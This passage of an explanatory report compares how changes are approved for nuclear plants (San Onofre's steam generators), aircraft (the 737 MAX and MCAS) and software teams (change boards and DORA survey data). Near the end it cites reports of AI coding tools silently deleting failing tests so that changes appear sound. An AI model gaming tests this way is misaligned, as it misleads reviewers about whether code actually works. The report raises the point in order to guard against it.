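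Whether ABAQUS would have passed the right test is still disputed. NRC inspectors closed the matter because the agency had accepted the program for "similar" applications at other plants, although the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that three reports Edison had cited were research, not approvals, and did not deal with steam generator tubes. Yet Dean's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015, states that Edison had demonstrated approval for the intended application.

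The NRC Office of the Inspector General also compared the screening with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changed methods that Edison had not listed. An experienced inspector who made the same comparison thought that at least 15 of the 41 computer codes in the relevant section should have gone through screening and evaluation. NRC staff replied that they did not have enough information to say. Some of the changes might legitimately have screened out, and 50.59 does not require an owner to keep records of those, so the NRC could not establish afterwards whether Edison had missed a change that needed approval.

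### The inspection that found nothing

The NRC had looked at this file before the new generators went into service. In August and September 2009, three inspectors reviewed 35 items at San Onofre, including the Unit 2 replacement, and agreed that none of the changes needed an amendment.

The inspector assigned to the steam generators had come to the job straight from college and was on about his second 50.59 inspection. He remembered spending two or three days on the file. Another team member had not finished qualifying. The inspector told the Inspector General that he would have expected the screening to include the unlisted methods. He said that if he found such a gap now and Edison could not justify it, he would issue a violation immediately.

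Two NRC branch chiefs who reviewed the file later were much more critical. They objected to unsupported statements, such as the claim that the new materials were "a vast improvement". They also said that the guidance required Edison to treat the changes as adverse, but Edison had instead redone safety analyses to show that requirements were still met. One said he would have had "absolutely no reasonable assurance" that the file could pass an inspection, but he could not tell from it whether Edison had needed an amendment.

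Later inspections did not make up for the weak one. A March 2010 report on the Unit 2 replacement relied partly on the 2009 result, and neither of two subsequent inspections at Unit 3 included a 50.59 review of that unit's steam generators. The NRC's guidance allowed 350 hours for inspecting a steam generator replacement, of which only about 60 were for design, including the 50.59 review.

### Would a fuller review have caught the flaw?

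The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009, and that there was "no assurance" it had been right to accept Edison's decision. The former head of the NRC's regional office called the generators, as designed, "basically unlicensable". He accepted that an amendment review would not have validated the design, but he thought reviewers would have questioned the 95% acceptance limit for the void fraction, because no other plant in the industry was above 90%.

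His former deputy also believed, in hindsight, that Edison had needed an amendment, though he could not say what anyone knew in 2009. The deputy at the time of the inquiry doubted that an amendment review would have helped. In the extracts in *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes*, he says that if an owner explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may simply accept that result.

NRC staff defended the rule. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) concluded that 50.59 was still adequate, even for major components, and that the faults in the file were "tangential to the technical cause of the problem". They promised more training and clearer guidance, but no increase in inspection hours. The rule's long record also supported their view. By the Inspector General's count, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators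 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and NRC managers knew of no similar failure.

The staff are right that the flow speeds from FIT-III would still have been wrong even if Edison had applied the correct test to ABAQUS. But this does not show that the screening was adequate or that an outside review would have been useless. The staff also call the design problem "unrecognized", which is true of the error itself but leaves out the repeated doubts about the model.

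The void fraction is the best evidence that an amendment review might have found the flaw, because a reviewer could have noticed an unusual limit without knowing that anything was wrong with FIT-III. But the official who raised it did so after the failure, and Edison could have answered a reviewer's questions with more of Mitsubishi's analysis. A fuller review would probably have made finding the flaw more likely, but the evidence does not show by how much.

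### Did Edison design around the NRC?

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC in 2012 to make Edison apply for an amendment. According to Dean's summary of the group's March 2015 comments on the NRC's draft decision, it argued that Edison had set out to avoid one. It cited a design specification that required the supplier to produce an engineering case for making the replacement under 50.59, without the NRC's prior approval. It also quoted a request for the supplier's written guarantee that the design was licensable.

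Dean set out the NRC's answer, which was that an owner may deliberately design a change to stay within the criteria. The industry guidance expressly allows owners to redesign a change so that it can go ahead without approval. The NRC also noted that it still inspects such changes, and that Edison had applied for amendments to the technical specifications in 2008. A separate investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had wilfully given inspectors incomplete information. The NRC declared the petition's requests moot because the plant had closed, but it also found that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with 50.59.

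Designing within the criteria is reasonable, and often safer, since it discourages large departures from the analysed plant. The specification's wording is a more serious problem, because it committed the supplier to justifying a conclusion before the design it depended on was finished. This gave the supplier a reason to argue for that conclusion in an evaluation that was supposed to be neutral. However, the quoted wording does not show that anyone knew of the design flaw, or that the wish to avoid an amendment caused it.

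### What a reviewer should have asked

A reviewer in 2009 could not have been expected to discover the error in FIT-III from Edison's file. But several questions would have led towards it:

- The screening lists limiting vibration as a design function. Where is the analysis showing that the new tubes and supports do this at least as well as the old ones?
- How did Mitsubishi calculate the flow speeds in that analysis, and has anyone checked them with an independent model? When an NRC researcher ran one in 2012, the results were inconsistent with the supplier's.
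- Is any design value outside the range of other plants? The 95% void fraction was.
- Who has objected to the design or the model, and what evidence settled each objection? Edison's own engineers and Mitsubishi's consultants both had concerns to report.

Two other checks would have exposed the faults in the paperwork. For every new method, the reviewer should have asked for the document in which the NRC approved it for that use. The reviewer should also have checked that every change listed in Edison's screening appeared in the safety analysis report, and that every change in the report was listed in the screening. The NRC specialist who reviewed the file in 2012 checked only that the listed changes appeared in the report, so he missed the 14 methods too.

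## Approving a change to a certified aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft by issuing a type certificate, which is the baseline for later changes. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the operating limits, and the list of regulations that the design had to meet. Unlike the owner of a nuclear plant, who can approve many changes alone, an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for any change that appreciably affects airworthiness. In practice, the FAA delegates much of that approval to the manufacturer's own employees.

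The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. Partway through, Boeing made one of the aircraft's flight-control functions much more powerful. Some of the FAA staff evaluating the aircraft were still using a description of the function from before the change. The function later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Minor and major changes

The first step, screening, is to classify the change as minor or major. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The definition has no numerical thresholds, so the result depends on what the person classifying the change considers appreciable.

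A company can approve a minor change by a method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any supporting data. The regulator may therefore never see a change that someone has wrongly classified as minor, a risk that also exists under the nuclear rule.

For a major change, the applicant must supply the data and show that the change and every area of the aircraft it affects comply with the regulations. A heavier engine, for example, affects the wing that carries it. The applicant must also tell the FAA how it showed compliance and sign a statement certifying compliance.

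The type of certificate depends on who is making the change and how large it is. The manufacturer usually applies to amend its own type certificate. Another firm, such as one that fits internet antennas to airliners, needs a supplemental type certificate to modify the manufacturer's design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, an applicant must apply for a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design.

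| Change | Test | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | A method the FAA accepts, with no need to submit data first |
| Major, by the certificate holder | Any other change | Usually an amended type certificate |
| Major, by another firm | Any other change | A supplemental type certificate |
| Very extensive | Needs a substantially complete investigation | A new type certificate |

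### Which year's standards apply

Airworthiness standards become stricter over time, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design instead of certifying a new one. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the FAA noted a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more designs with many successive changes. It responded with the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, which covers both amended and supplemental type certificates.

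The rule starts from the position that the change, and the areas it affects, must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The applicant may use an earlier version of a standard in three cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The FAA finds that the change does not affect the area in question.
- The change does affect the area, but the FAA finds that meeting the current standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

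A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The applicant generally cannot use a version of a standard older than the one in the existing type certificate. The FAA writes special conditions for novel or unusual features that current standards do not adequately cover. An application to change an airliner is valid for five years, so a manufacturer cannot keep old standards indefinitely by applying early.

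Suppose a conversion firm wants to turn a passenger jet into a freighter by cutting a large door in its side. The firm did not build the aircraft, so it needs a supplemental type certificate. If the FAA decides that the original assumptions about loads on the fuselage no longer hold, the change is significant, and the door and surrounding structure must meet current standards unless that would be impractical or add little to safety. The engines can stay under the older standards if the FAA finds that the conversion does not affect them.

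Unlike the nuclear formula for radiation doses, the rule also accounts for accumulated changes. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones, so ten modest modifications could add up to a significant change. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) has a section on the cumulative effects of sequential changes. The decision determines only which standards apply, and someone still has to find out whether the changed aircraft is safe.

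### Changes to airborne software

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual guidance for aircraft software. Each piece of software has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is level A and needs the most verification, much of it by someone other than the developer. Failure of level E software has no effect on safety.

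When the software changes, the developer does a change impact analysis to find what else the change affects. An engineer traces the altered requirement through the design and code to the tests, and looks for effects on timing, memory, inputs, outputs and other functions that use the same data. The engineer also checks whether the aircraft will behave differently for its crew. The developer then repeats the tests and reviews that the change has made out of date. The analysis also helps to show whether the change is minor or major.

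The number of altered lines is a poor guide to how rigorously a change must be verified. If an engineer raises a single stored limit on how far a control surface may move, the code may be almost identical, but a failure of that software could be much more dangerous. The required level of verification comes from a safety assessment of the whole system. If nobody repeats that assessment, the developer may thoroughly verify the new version to a level that is no longer high enough. Verification also mainly shows that software meets its requirements, so it cannot make up for an unsafe requirement.

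### Approval by company staff

The FAA's delegation programme for companies is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The delegated staff at Boeing, known as authorised representatives, are supposed to act for the FAA, not the company. For each part of a certification project, the FAA decides which findings to keep and which to delegate, and it can change these decisions as the project goes on.

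By November 2016, four months before the 737 MAX was certified, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020).

### What MCAS first did

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The fullest account of its development is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

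The new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the aircraft flies a tight spiral at high speed, the control column's resistance slackened, but the FAA required a smooth force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to software.

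The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a pilot command. The first version activated only at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees. Airliners do not turn that sharply in normal service, so MCAS would rarely have acted with passengers aboard.

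According to notes from a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabiliser. One of the authorised representatives, who was supposed to be acting for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

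Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS. Its employees had repeatedly named the function to the FAA and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that the Speed Trim description was technically accurate, but objected that the description made MCAS look less important than it was. A reviewer with limited time would probably look harder at an unfamiliar function than at an extension of one that had flown for years.

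In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel of regulators similarly thought that Boeing should have treated MCAS as a novelty and clearly pointed it out to the FAA's technical staff. The staff would then probably have written an issue paper, which records a significant certification question and how it was settled. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

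### The stronger version

Early in 2016, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so engineers extended MCAS. It could now act at speeds down to about Mach 0.2, including those used around take-off and landing, and move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time, more than four times as far as before.

| | First version | Version after March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
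| Speed range | About Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | About Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Where it could act | A test manoeuvre outside normal flight | Nearly the whole speed range, if the angle of attack read high |

The change also removed a protection. At low speed, MCAS had to act on the angle of attack without also requiring a high g-force, because a slow stall does not produce one. Since MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors on any flight, a single faulty sensor could now activate it.

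Boeing's senior managers on the programme approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. Boeing's stated reason was that MCAS operated far outside normal flight, which had been a fair description of the first version. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

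The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the change either. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the official told investigators that nobody had mentioned it.

### Who at the FAA knew

One part of the FAA had to decide whether the aircraft met the airworthiness standards, and a separate part, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, had to decide how much extra training 737 pilots would need to fly it. Boeing had promised itself and its customers that Level B training, a few hours on a computer or tablet, would be enough. Level D would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator and cost airlines far more.

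The training evaluators depended on Forkner's team for information about the aircraft, but that team also had to secure Level B. In a December 2014 email quoted by the Justice Department (2021), Forkner, the chief technical pilot, wrote that he expected colleagues to blame him for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars if the company lost Level B. Someone in that position has a strong incentive not to bring regulators bad news, whether or not he acts on it.

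Boeing briefed the evaluators on MCAS in June 2015 and correctly described it as limited to high-speed turns. In August 2016 the evaluators provisionally granted Level B, assuming the aircraft's systems would not change significantly. MCAS had changed more than four months earlier. The condition in their approval was sensible, but it could work only if Boeing reported the change or the evaluators had another way to learn of it.

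On 15 November 2016, Forkner noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because no one had told either of them. A week later Boeing returned the FAA's draft training report with a proposal to delete references to MCAS, and in January 2017 Forkner reminded the FAA to delete them. Neither the published report nor the manuals given to US airlines mentioned MCAS.

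American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general's findings that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change, but it told the committee that it had shared the expanded range with the FAA many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests.

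Both accounts can be true, because Boeing took telling the flight-test staff to mean telling the FAA, but the Evaluation Group was a separate organisation with different managers. Nobody had to make sure that everyone whose approval depended on the old design heard about a change. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that even some of the last flight tests, in late 2016, used the older, weaker version because Boeing was still updating the software.

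The certification plans should have connected these groups. When committee staff asked who would tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, Boeing's former chief project engineer replied that those plans would have to be updated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had updated neither the plans nor the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version.

### What the safety assessment missed

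Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react to it. Its engineers had typically seen a reaction time of about four seconds when MCAS activated without cause. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing put this finding in an internal design document in 2015 and kept it in later revisions. It never gave the finding to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

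The reaction time mattered because the severity of a failure determines how much protection a system needs. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should cause a catastrophe. Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor, so the single-sensor design was formally acceptable. In a separate analysis, Boeing rated a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but accepted the risk because it considered the failure extremely unlikely. According to the inspector general, as reported in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA never reviewed that analysis because Boeing considered it an internal document.

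Boeing had already fitted an earlier, safer version of MCAS to a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. A reviewer who asked why the 737 version had none of these features would have found most of the problem without reading any code.

Boeing's own staff came close to catching the flaws in MCAS. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, another adviser asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague answered, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. An engineer then asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue and was told that they probably were not, although a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser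 badly out of position, as happened in both crashes.

These were good questions, and Boeing closed them without a thorough investigation. The chief project engineer who had approved the redesign told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. By his account, he had approved the change without knowing important details about it, much as the FAA had.

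The FAA also gave up two chances to examine the analysis. It had originally kept the authority to approve the safety analyses for the stabiliser and the flight-control computers. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version of the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the flight-control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing, whose staff gave the final approval. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March.

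### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor gave a high angle-of-attack reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The Indonesian investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. The FAA's training evaluators learned of the redesign only after this crash.

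The FAA then reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time. In a February 2019 draft, it noted gaps in what Boeing had supplied but identified no breach of the rules. It also found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the safety assessment without other documents. The assessment would therefore not have met the nuclear standard for a written evaluation.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, after another false reading set off MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. Before allowing it back into service, the FAA listed the problems to be fixed, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the total amount it could move the stabiliser.

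An accurate description might have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose, though that judgement benefits from hindsight. A better description would also have had to lead someone to question the reaction times. The effect on the training evaluators is clearer. If they had known, their reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual would have disappeared.

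### How the criminal cases ended

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training evaluators. The prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for about $2.5 billion and Boeing's promise to improve its compliance programme. In a statement of facts, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had intentionally concealed the redesign from November 2016 onwards.

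That statement bound Boeing but not the pilots. Prosecutors charged Forkner later that year. A jury acquitted him on 23 March 2022, according to a note added to the Justice Department's press release *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The jury took less than two hours to clear him of four counts of wire fraud (Koenig, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, 2022). His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes (AVweb, *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, 2022). One juror told FLYING (2022) that it was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

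According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms in December 2024. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. FLYING's *Justice Department Reaches Non-Prosecution Deal With Boeing Over 737 Max Crashes* put the cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion, including a penalty and money for victims' families.

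The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Some of the families appealed, but the appeals court ruled against them in March 2026, refused a rehearing in May and closed the matter in June. Boeing never went to trial, so the admissions in the 2021 statement remain the main official account of what its technical pilots knew. The jury's verdict is a reason for caution about what the statement says of Forkner's intent, but the evaluators had outdated information whatever he intended.

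### Arguments for and against delegation

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the work alone. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all of it in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Certifying an airliner involves many thousands of compliance findings, most of them routine. If FAA engineers had to make every one, they would have less time for the few that need an outsider.

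The other argument is that a manufacturer's specialists work on its designs every day and know details that a regulator may never see. The MCAS record partly supports this, since the person who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorised representative, and an outsider might not have known enough to ask.

But that representative was not required to tell the FAA, and did not. Delegation put someone with the right expertise on the problem, but the FAA did not benefit from that expertise. The same arrangement allowed another representative to agree to a plan for describing MCAS, even though the plan's stated purpose was to avoid more scrutiny.

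There is also evidence of direct pressure. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action, unconnected with the Lion Air crash, against Boeing over undue pressure on the company's authorised staff. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA did not accept the reply. Two more investigations followed, in 2019 and 2020. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that Boeing's structure did not make its authorised staff adequately independent.

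Moving decisions back to the FAA would not remove all the pressure. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. Boeing had built some 787s to the disputed design before the FAA approved it, and some FAA officials believed the company was betting that managers would take its side. Later, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of returning the MAX to service, and they concerned the assumption about pilot reactions that had proved wrong.

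Delegation therefore seems most defensible for routine findings against well-understood standards, where a mistake is likely to show. It is much harder to defend for new functions and for assumptions about human behaviour, because there the regulator needs to check the judgement of what counts as new or safe. To delegate on this basis, the FAA has to know which findings are routine. According to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the inspector general found in the 2021 report that the agency relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes.

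### The 2020 act and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act addresses several of the gaps in the MCAS case:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features.
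- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with them.
- An expert panel had to review delegation and safety culture at manufacturers.

The disclosure duty would require Boeing to share the redesign and the ten-second reaction. But a manufacturer still has to recognise which information is critical, and Boeing's engineers had rated MCAS as less dangerous than it was.

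The act also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX missed it, and in December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements to the fleet. Because the exemption was public and conditional, it is easier to judge than an informal exception, but it also shows that legislators can lift a statutory limit when a large programme depends on it.

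The FAA expert panel (2024) reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews. Boeing's authorised staff were among those who doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all 53 in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

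The FAA's oversight of Boeing was still weak in autumn 2024. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations about the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories and found that the agency still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure. The inspector general also found that the FAA had not shown how it would resolve them, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). These findings concern production more than design changes, but many of the same questions about independence arise when a company employee signs on the FAA's behalf.

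In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly over an allegation that an employee had pressed one of the authorised staff to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn that authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Alternating lets the agency regularly compare its own inspections with Boeing's, which full delegation would not.

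Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 report were still open in June 2026. One is to update the changed product rule to address new technology in old designs and the rule's exceptions. In August 2026 the rule still had the same tests for a significant change and the same three exceptions. The other recommendation concerns the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which agreed by email to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The inspector general wants the group to document its approvals formally and keep records of the flight tests it relies on, including what each test covered and found.

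## Reviewing frequent software changes

Reviewers can have months to evaluate a nuclear modification or a new flight-control function. A software team may release several changes a day, too many to write a full evaluation of each one. Some companies send proposed changes to a committee called a change advisory board. Others rely on a colleague's review of the code, automated tests and a gradual release that engineers can stop and reverse. Many companies combine the two approaches.

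### How a change advisory board works

Most boards follow some version of ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. Anyone who wants a change files a request. It describes the change and the reason for it, lists the systems affected and proposes a time. The request should also include test results and a rollback plan, which explains how staff would restore the previous version. A useful plan names the person who decides whether to roll back and estimates how long the rollback would take.

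Each request is screened by assigning it a risk class, which determines how it gets approved. EDUCAUSE's *IT Change Management* (2018), a guide for universities, describes three common types of change. The examples below are from a hypothetical bank.

| Route | Who approves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The board approves this type of change once, in advance | Renewing a website's security certificate |
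| Normal | The board, or more senior managers if the cost or risk is high | Moving the payments database to a new version |
| Emergency | A few people at short notice, with the full paperwork afterwards | Closing a security hole that attackers are already using |

Staff still have to record standard changes, but someone close to the work can approve them. The website Continuous Delivery (2010) explains that very costly or risky changes go to the company's executive board.

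Change review boards often meet weekly or fortnightly, with members from operations, security and the affected business departments. They seldom read code, but are better placed to notice that two teams plan to work on the same system on the same night, or that a release would fall on a bank's busiest day.

In guidance from the network equipment maker Cisco, a change manager audits changes after release to check whether the work matched the request and whether the risk level was right. The manager also runs the reviews of changes that went wrong. Auditing risk levels matters most for standard changes, because the board never sees them individually.

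### Peer review, tests and staged release

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google Cloud, is the best-known critic of approval boards. DevOps combines developing software with running it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review of individual changes, backed by automated checks and monitoring. Many companies add staged release and automatic rollback, and each of these controls catches different faults.

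| Control | How it works | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Another engineer reads the change before it joins the main code | Mistakes in logic, and code that does not do what its author intended | An assumption the whole team shares |
| Automated tests | A computer runs a set of checks on every change | Features that used to work and no longer do | Any condition nobody wrote a test for |
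| Staged release | A few machines get the change first, and the rest follow in steps | Crashes and slowdowns that appear only in real use | Rare or slow faults |
| Automatic rollback | The system restores the old version if errors pass a set limit | No extra faults, but it shortens the harm from those that monitoring detects | Damage that the old version cannot undo |

Engineers call the first small group of machines to receive a change a "canary" and the wait before the next step "bake time". A canary is very good at revealing faults that affect every machine, but much less good at revealing rare ones. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a canary of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine.

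Teams can also set automatic limits that a colleague's approval does not override. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) gives the example of a check that blocks a change if it would raise computing costs above a threshold.

Staged release works best when faults show up quickly and engineers can reverse them. Many software faults meet both conditions, but the bypass at Flixborough ran for two months before it failed and caused an irreversible explosion, and the steam generator at San Onofre ran for about 11 months before it failed. A few days of bake time would not have revealed either problem.

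### What the DORA surveys found

DORA's case against boards comes from surveys of people who work in software. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, in *Accelerate* (2018), drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations, collected over four years. The research measured performance in four ways:

- lead time, from an engineer committing a change to the change running in production;
- how often the team releases changes;
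- how long it takes to restore service after a failure;
- the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that degrade the service and need fixing.

Forsgren and colleagues found that approval by an outside manager or board correlated with worse results on the first three measures and had no correlation with the failure rate. They concluded that external approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Teams with peer review, or with no approval process, performed better. However, they also found that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance. These results therefore give little reason to expect worse performance from a company that keeps its board for a few risky changes.

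The 2019 survey had almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It also found support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches.

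Respondents who understood their organisation's approval process well were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. A company that can't abolish its approval board might therefore benefit just from explaining how to get a change approved.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

These are correlations from surveys taken at one point in time, so they cannot show that boards cause poor performance. The 2019 report notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, in which case the failures came first. Part of the 2.6 figure also follows almost by definition, because lead time includes any days a finished change spends waiting for the board. A slow board therefore pushes a team towards the lowest group even if it does no other harm.

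The 2019 survey recorded the failure rate, the measure that matters most for safety, in six broad bands. The lowest was 0–15%, and the typical answer was in this band for three of the four performance groups. If a board cut its company's failure rate from 12% to 2%, the company's answer would not change. The survey could detect a large effect of boards on failures, but probably not a modest one.

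The change failure rate also consistently failed to fit with the other measures in DORA's own analysis, according to RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm. In 2024 DORA added a second measure of stability, the share of releases that were unplanned fixes for problems in production.

DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached people who already knew about DevOps. In 2019, 38% of respondents worked in technology companies, 5% in healthcare and pharmaceuticals and 3% in energy. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, recommended the book but wanted other teams to confirm the results by different methods. He said he was wary partly because its conclusions agreed with much of what he already advocated.

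Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since provided one such check by analysing about a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, instead of relying only on people's estimates. According to Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of all the changes and 3.8% of the major ones led to an incident. Both rates would fall in DORA's lowest band, although the rate for major changes is more than twice the overall rate.

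The FCA's results partly support each side. *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (Simmons & Simmons, 2021) includes extracts showing that firms that released changes more often had higher success rates, as DORA would predict. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than those with newer arrangements. These findings are also correlations, and governance covers much more than a board.

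### AI-written code

DORA's recent surveys suggest that AI tools put more strain on these controls. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget. The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*). By then, AI use was associated with faster delivery, but often still with lower stability, according to Harvey's summary (2025, *DORA 2025*). DORA changed how it measured these effects between the two surveys, so the results do not show whether the loss of stability grew or shrank. AI tools have also improved a great deal since 2025.

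DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier that helps well-run teams and worsens the problems of struggling ones. In a passage from the foreword quoted by QA Financial's *Google's DORA finds AI adoption surging despite maze of risks*, Gene Kim, a co-author of *Accelerate*, lists "silently deleted tests" among the problems he has seen AI cause. If an AI tool deletes a failing test, the remaining tests pass and the change looks sound. Teams can guard against this by requiring a separate approval for any change that removes or weakens a test.

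Kim also argues that controls must speed up along with development. If the number of changes doubles, a board that meets for an hour a week has half as much time for each one. Peer reviewers have the same problem, since AI can produce code faster than a colleague can read it.

### The case for boards

Defenders of boards can point to three jobs that a fast release system does not automatically do.

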